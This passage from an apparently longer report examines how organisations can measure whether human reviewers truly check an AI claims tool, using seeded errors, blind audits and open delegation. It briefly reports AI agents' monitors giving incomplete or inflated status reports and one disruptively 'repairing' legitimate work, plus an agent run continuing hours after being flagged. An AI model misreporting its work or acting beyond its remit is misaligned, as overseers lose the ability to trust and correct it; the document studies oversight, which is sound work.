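| Seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | Kinds of mistake that nobody planted | Planting obvious errors, or warning colleagues |
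| Randomly varied recommendations | How far the tool determines decisions | Whether the tool or the reviewer is right | Working carefully only when a claim looks like a test |

A simple calculation may show that proper review is impossible, even without the time logs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of cases, multiplied by the time each needs, must fit within the reviewers' available time. The claims desk fails this test because it has time to check at most 15% of its files.

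Logs can also show how long it takes to act on a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends timing each step from an AI agent's action to the fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A long delay between review and fix can mean that reviewers lack the power to stop problems they see, or that they needed time to investigate.

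*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares each reviewer's override rate with the tool's measured error rate. If the tool is wrong on 3% of claims and a reviewer handles 300 a day, the chance that the tool makes no mistakes on those claims in a day is about 1 in 9,000. A single day without overrides is therefore suspicious, unless that reviewer gets unusually easy files.

The log should also record what the reviewer changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who rewrites an AI's explanation of a claim but keeps the AI's decision. An insurer that counted such edits as overrides would greatly overestimate how much its reviewers decide.

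*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking later outcomes by recording whether each defect was found during review, after review or only once the work was in use. These records omit defects that nobody finds, so they can overstate the share that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 28 of the tool's 90 mistakes in a day and appeals later expose another five. The recorded catch rate would be 85% (28 of 33), when the true rate was 31% (28 of 90).

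A blind second review finds some of those missing mistakes. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* for auditing finished work without knowing how its author produced it. On the claims desk, the second reviewer would get the full file but neither the recommendation nor the first decision. Lijo uses the standard rule that an audit finding no mistakes needs a sample of about 3 divided by the acceptable error rate for 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1% of agreed claims are wrong, the insurer would have to audit about 300 of them and find no mistakes, which takes 40 hours at 8 minutes each.

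### Varying the recommendation without harming claimants

Randomly reversing recommendations is the most direct form of the counterfactual test. The insurer can do this safely on copies of closed claims. On live claims, it would mean deliberately giving reviewers bad advice about a claimant's money. That is defensible only if someone independently determines the right answer before any decision goes out, which is expensive.

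Hiding the recommendation is a gentler method. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes trials that randomly assign each case to be decided with or without the algorithm's help, so the same person works both ways. The insurer could hide the recommendation on a few randomly chosen claims and later compare it with the reviewer's decision. This would show how often reviewers agree with the tool when they can't see its recommendation, which the insurer's ordinary records don't show.

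In the earlier example, reviewers agreed with the tool 99% of the time when they saw its advice and 95% of the time when they didn't, which meant they were signing about 80% of claims unread. If the 95% came from a test on 400 claims, it would have a margin of error of about two points, so the share signed unread could be anywhere from 67% to 86%. The estimate also depends on reviewers judging a claim without advice as they would judge any claim they read.

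If the tool is better than the reviewers, hiding its advice means some claimants get worse decisions. A second check on the claims reviewed without advice would reduce that risk. Reviewers should also know that the insurer runs such tests, even if they don't know when.

### Thirty caught out of ninety-six

Seeded errors have long been used outside AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must also process samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues want the companies building the most advanced AI to plant flawed proposals in the same way and report how many their staff override. *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the UK data regulator, the ICO, suggests a form of "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

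The insurer could take closed claims whose correct outcomes it has established, disguise the names, attach wrong recommendations and put them in the queue. If the software blocks the resulting letters and payments, missed errors won't harm anyone.

The number of errors it needs depends on the precision it wants. Let *c* be the true catch rate. To estimate *c* to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the insurer needs about

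*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / 0.10²

The product *c*(1 − *c*) is largest when *c* is 0.5, so the test needs at most 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96, seeded errors. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would take four times as many.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 96 planted errors, or 31%, with a 95% range of roughly 22% to 41%. An insurer that has told its board "our reviewers catch the tool's mistakes" would have to say instead that they catch about three in ten of the kinds it planted. At that rate, on a day with 90 wrong recommendations, about 62 would get through, so review would lower the error rate from 3% to about 2.1%.

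The true catch rate may be even lower. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The ten reviewers have time to check at most 15% of files properly, so catching 31% of the planted errors suggests that they were good at picking suspicious files or that some errors were visible at a glance.

A catch rate also means little without the false alarms. A reviewer who overrode half of all claims at random would catch about half of the seeded errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore combine the two in a standard measure of sensitivity:

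*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The random reviewer scores 0. One who catches half of the errors while wrongly overriding only 5% of good recommendations scores 1.645. The insurer needs both correct and wrong recommendations in its test to calculate this score. Gan and Gan also stress that a test covers only the kinds of error it contains. If the insurer plants burst-pipe claims that the tool has called slow leaks, it won't learn how well reviewers spot forged invoices.

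The result is a poor basis for judging individual reviewers. If ten reviewers share ninety-six errors, each sees about ten, and a reviewer who catches three of ten could have a true catch rate between 7% and 65%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which examined this problem at airports, recommends pooling enough data and using many threat items that represent what screeners need to find.

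The insurer also can't tell from 30 catches out of 96 why reviewers missed the rest. It could repeat the test with twelve minutes per file. If reviewers then caught 80, the main problem was lack of time. If they still caught about 30, the insurer would need to look at what information the file gives them, what happens to their overrides, and whether they defer to the tool.

### Changing how reviewers decide

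A popular remedy for deference is to make reviewers record a decision before they see the tool's. This was one of the designs that worked in Buçinca and her co-authors' 2021 experiment, but it didn't help in the 2026 heart-sound trial when the AI failed. Both results could be right, because the earlier experiment compared several designs against explanations, while the later one changed only whether people judged before or after seeing the advice, and used an AI whose advertised accuracy was badly out of date. Still, the later result is a good reason not to rely on judging first as a safeguard.

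It may still be useful as a measurement, because it records an unaided decision on every claim. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help preserve skill, though it takes extra time. But a reviewer with 72 seconds will probably enter a quick guess.

The tool could instead present the best case for each option. For the burst pipe, it might cite the stained photograph as a reason to refuse and page six of the plumber's report as a reason to pay. In the Anthropic trial, the agent rarely explained the alternative. Presenting both cases addresses that, but the trial didn't test it. The tool also can't cite the plumber's report if it has missed it.

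Arguing against good recommendations is also risky. If the tool is right on 97 claims in 100, and the opposing case leads reviewers to reject just 4% of those 97 recommendations, they will make about four new mistakes, more than the three they could have corrected. The method therefore suits finely balanced claims better than routine ones.

Caps on cases per reviewer have better evidence behind them, though not from AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average. On the claims desk, six hours at 8 minutes per file gives a cap of 45 files. The cap would have to replace any target for claims closed per hour, because such targets can reward quick acceptance, as Gaube and colleagues note.

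The right cap has to come from measurement. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. A cap also doesn't make checking worthwhile to the person doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline marks. These were design workshops, so they show which approaches people found helpful, not which caught the most errors.

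### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

If reviewers have to give a reason only when they override, agreeing is quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting a reason whether they agree or override. If both take equal paperwork, *K* drops out of the earlier override rule, so a reviewer who would suffer equally for wrongly agreeing and wrongly overriding again needs to be only 50% sure the tool is wrong before overriding it. No trial seems to have tested whether this works.

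Spending 20 seconds writing a reason for each of 3,000 claims would also take 1,000 minutes, more than a quarter of the team's day. A quicker version would ask only for the page number of the decisive evidence, whichever way the reviewer decides. Reviewers could copy the number from the tool, so an auditor would need to look up a sample of the cited pages.

Making the forms for agreeing and overriding equal won't help if overriding damages a reviewer's career. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. An insurer could drop individual agreement targets and have an auditor judge overrides alongside claims where the reviewer agreed with the tool, without knowing which are which, so that overrides aren't held to a stricter standard. This protects a reviewer whose well-reasoned override turns out badly, but not one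 who overrides carelessly.

The evidence for protecting staff from reprisals when they override a tool is indirect. Allegheny's call workers overrode many wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't always deter overrides. The naviHealth allegations suggest that the threat of discipline can, but they don't show how much a policy against reprisals would help.

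### Monitoring the tool centrally

Individual reviewers see too few mistakes to notice easily that a tool is getting worse. Suppose ten reviewers each properly check 42 files a day, and the tool's error rate rises from 3% to 10%. Each reviewer would find about four mistakes a day instead of one, which they might put down to chance. The team's daily total would rise from about 13 to 42, which anyone tracking it would easily notice.

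Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches the tool across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. They add a third layer for compliance with rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report while a clinical safety officer looks for trends.

Gan and Gan recommend scoring the tool by itself on fresh cases from current work. A fall in its score can reveal a failure that produces no error message, such as one caused by the insurer starting to take a new kind of claim. They also suggest testing people with and without the tool. If people using the tool do worse than the separate scores predict, they may be deferring to it, or both may be relying on the same evidence.

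Central monitoring is better at detecting a broken tool than at catching an error in one person's claim. If the tool gets 3% of claims wrong every day, the error rate stays steady and triggers no alert, but 90 people still get the wrong answer.

### Delegating openly

A cap of 45 files per reviewer would leave 2,550 of the day's 3,000 claims unreviewed. The insurer could hire more reviewers, let the backlog grow, or openly delegate some decisions to the tool.

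For example, a committee with the power to do so might let the tool settle cracked-window claims under €500 for one year. The written approval would name the committee members, require the tool to pass any claim with conflicting documents to a reviewer, and set an error rate at which the arrangement stops. Claimants would learn that software had made the decision and how to get a person to reconsider it. Reviewers would decide all other claims.

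The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* offers British employers a similar choice. Either a person properly considers every candidate, or the employer accepts that it is making automated decisions and applies the legal safeguards. In one example, a manager studies the candidates a tool marks "green" but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them, so those rejections are automated even though the manager made the final click.

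In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for setting limits in advance. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having it, while reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to stop it from disclosing something confidential. Its owner should therefore decide beforehand what it may do and when it must ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

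On this view, whoever sets the rules must answer for what follows, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. At the insurer, that would move responsibility from a reviewer in the moral crumple zone to the committee. Baum and colleagues recognise that rules written in advance can also create an illusion of control.

To determine when an organisation can stop checking a tool, Lijo derives a break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves. With the earlier figures of €6 for a check and €250 of harm from a wrong decision, the break-even rate is 2.4%, assuming that a check catches every mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below 2.4% would take about 125 audits that find no mistakes.

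This test is harsh. A tool with a true error rate of 2% is good enough to delegate to by this standard, but it would pass only about 8% of the time. A larger audit that tolerates a few mistakes would be fairer.

Some decisions may be too important to delegate, however low an AI's measured error rate. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish a list of decisions they reserve for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model internally. Companies would also have to report any case where an AI agent made one of those decisions.

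### A healthcare platform written by AI agents

A small software project gives one example of this division of work. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) interviewed a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She couldn't have written the code herself, and she couldn't realistically oversee it by reading all of it.

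She described each feature and approved a plan. One agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent reviewed the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. The change then went to a private test version, where she could try it. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and file permissions kept the agents away from live data. For hard decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question separately and compare their reasons.

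She had handed over the coding and much of the review, but kept control of what entered production. She told the interviewers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and the project deliberately recreated faults to see whether its tests caught them. This is the same idea as seeding errors for reviewers.

The safeguards still failed in ways she couldn't easily see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. Worst of all, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

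Her final approval therefore gave her real authority only where she had evidence that didn't depend on the agents. She could see when a scheduling page didn't work and refuse to release it. But if a monitor wrongly reported that the backups were sound, she lacked the information she needed to object, like a claims reviewer whose summary omits the plumber's report.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is encouraging for a builder without formal training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. The account also comes from one operator describing her own system, although Ferris and Bonilla checked it against project records where they could. They had no comparison project, so they can't say whether her method led to fewer defects. The case shows that someone can delegate most of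 the work and keep a meaningful veto over part of it.

### What open delegation could cost

Open delegation is more honest than having people sign claims they haven't read. It may also be more accurate, even with the same staff. In the earlier calculation, ten reviewers who concentrated on the riskiest claims caught about 40 mistakes a day, if the insurer could tell which claims those were. In the seeded-error example, reviewers who divided their time among all 3,000 claims caught the equivalent of 28 a day. But under open delegation, nobody would look at the 2,550 claims not selected for review unless a claimant appealed.

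Critics can reply that even a hurried reviewer might object. Each of the 28 mistakes that reviewers catch matters to a claimant. Staff can also notice that a whole policy is wrong, refuse to take part, or tell a journalist. Much of what the public knows about naviHealth's targets came from people who worked under them, and there would have been fewer of these witnesses if software had made every decision.

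A supporter of open delegation could answer that a person who never opens the files isn't much of a witness either. I find this persuasive for minor matters such as cracked windows, but much less so for decisions that could ruin someone.

Open delegation can also leave nobody able to take over when the tool fails. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first broke down, because staff had stopped practising. An organisation with a weaker checker detected 86.8% while it worked and 75.0% when it first broke down. These figures are simulated, but regulators already guard against the same problem elsewhere. Gan and Gan note that a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An insurer could have its reviewers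 decide a random sample of the delegated claims without the tool, which would keep them in practice and audit the tool.

Finally, where the law requires a person to make the decision, a committee can't delegate it to a tool, however accurate the tool is. The insurer would then have to either handle fewer claims or pay for enough reviewers to do the job properly.
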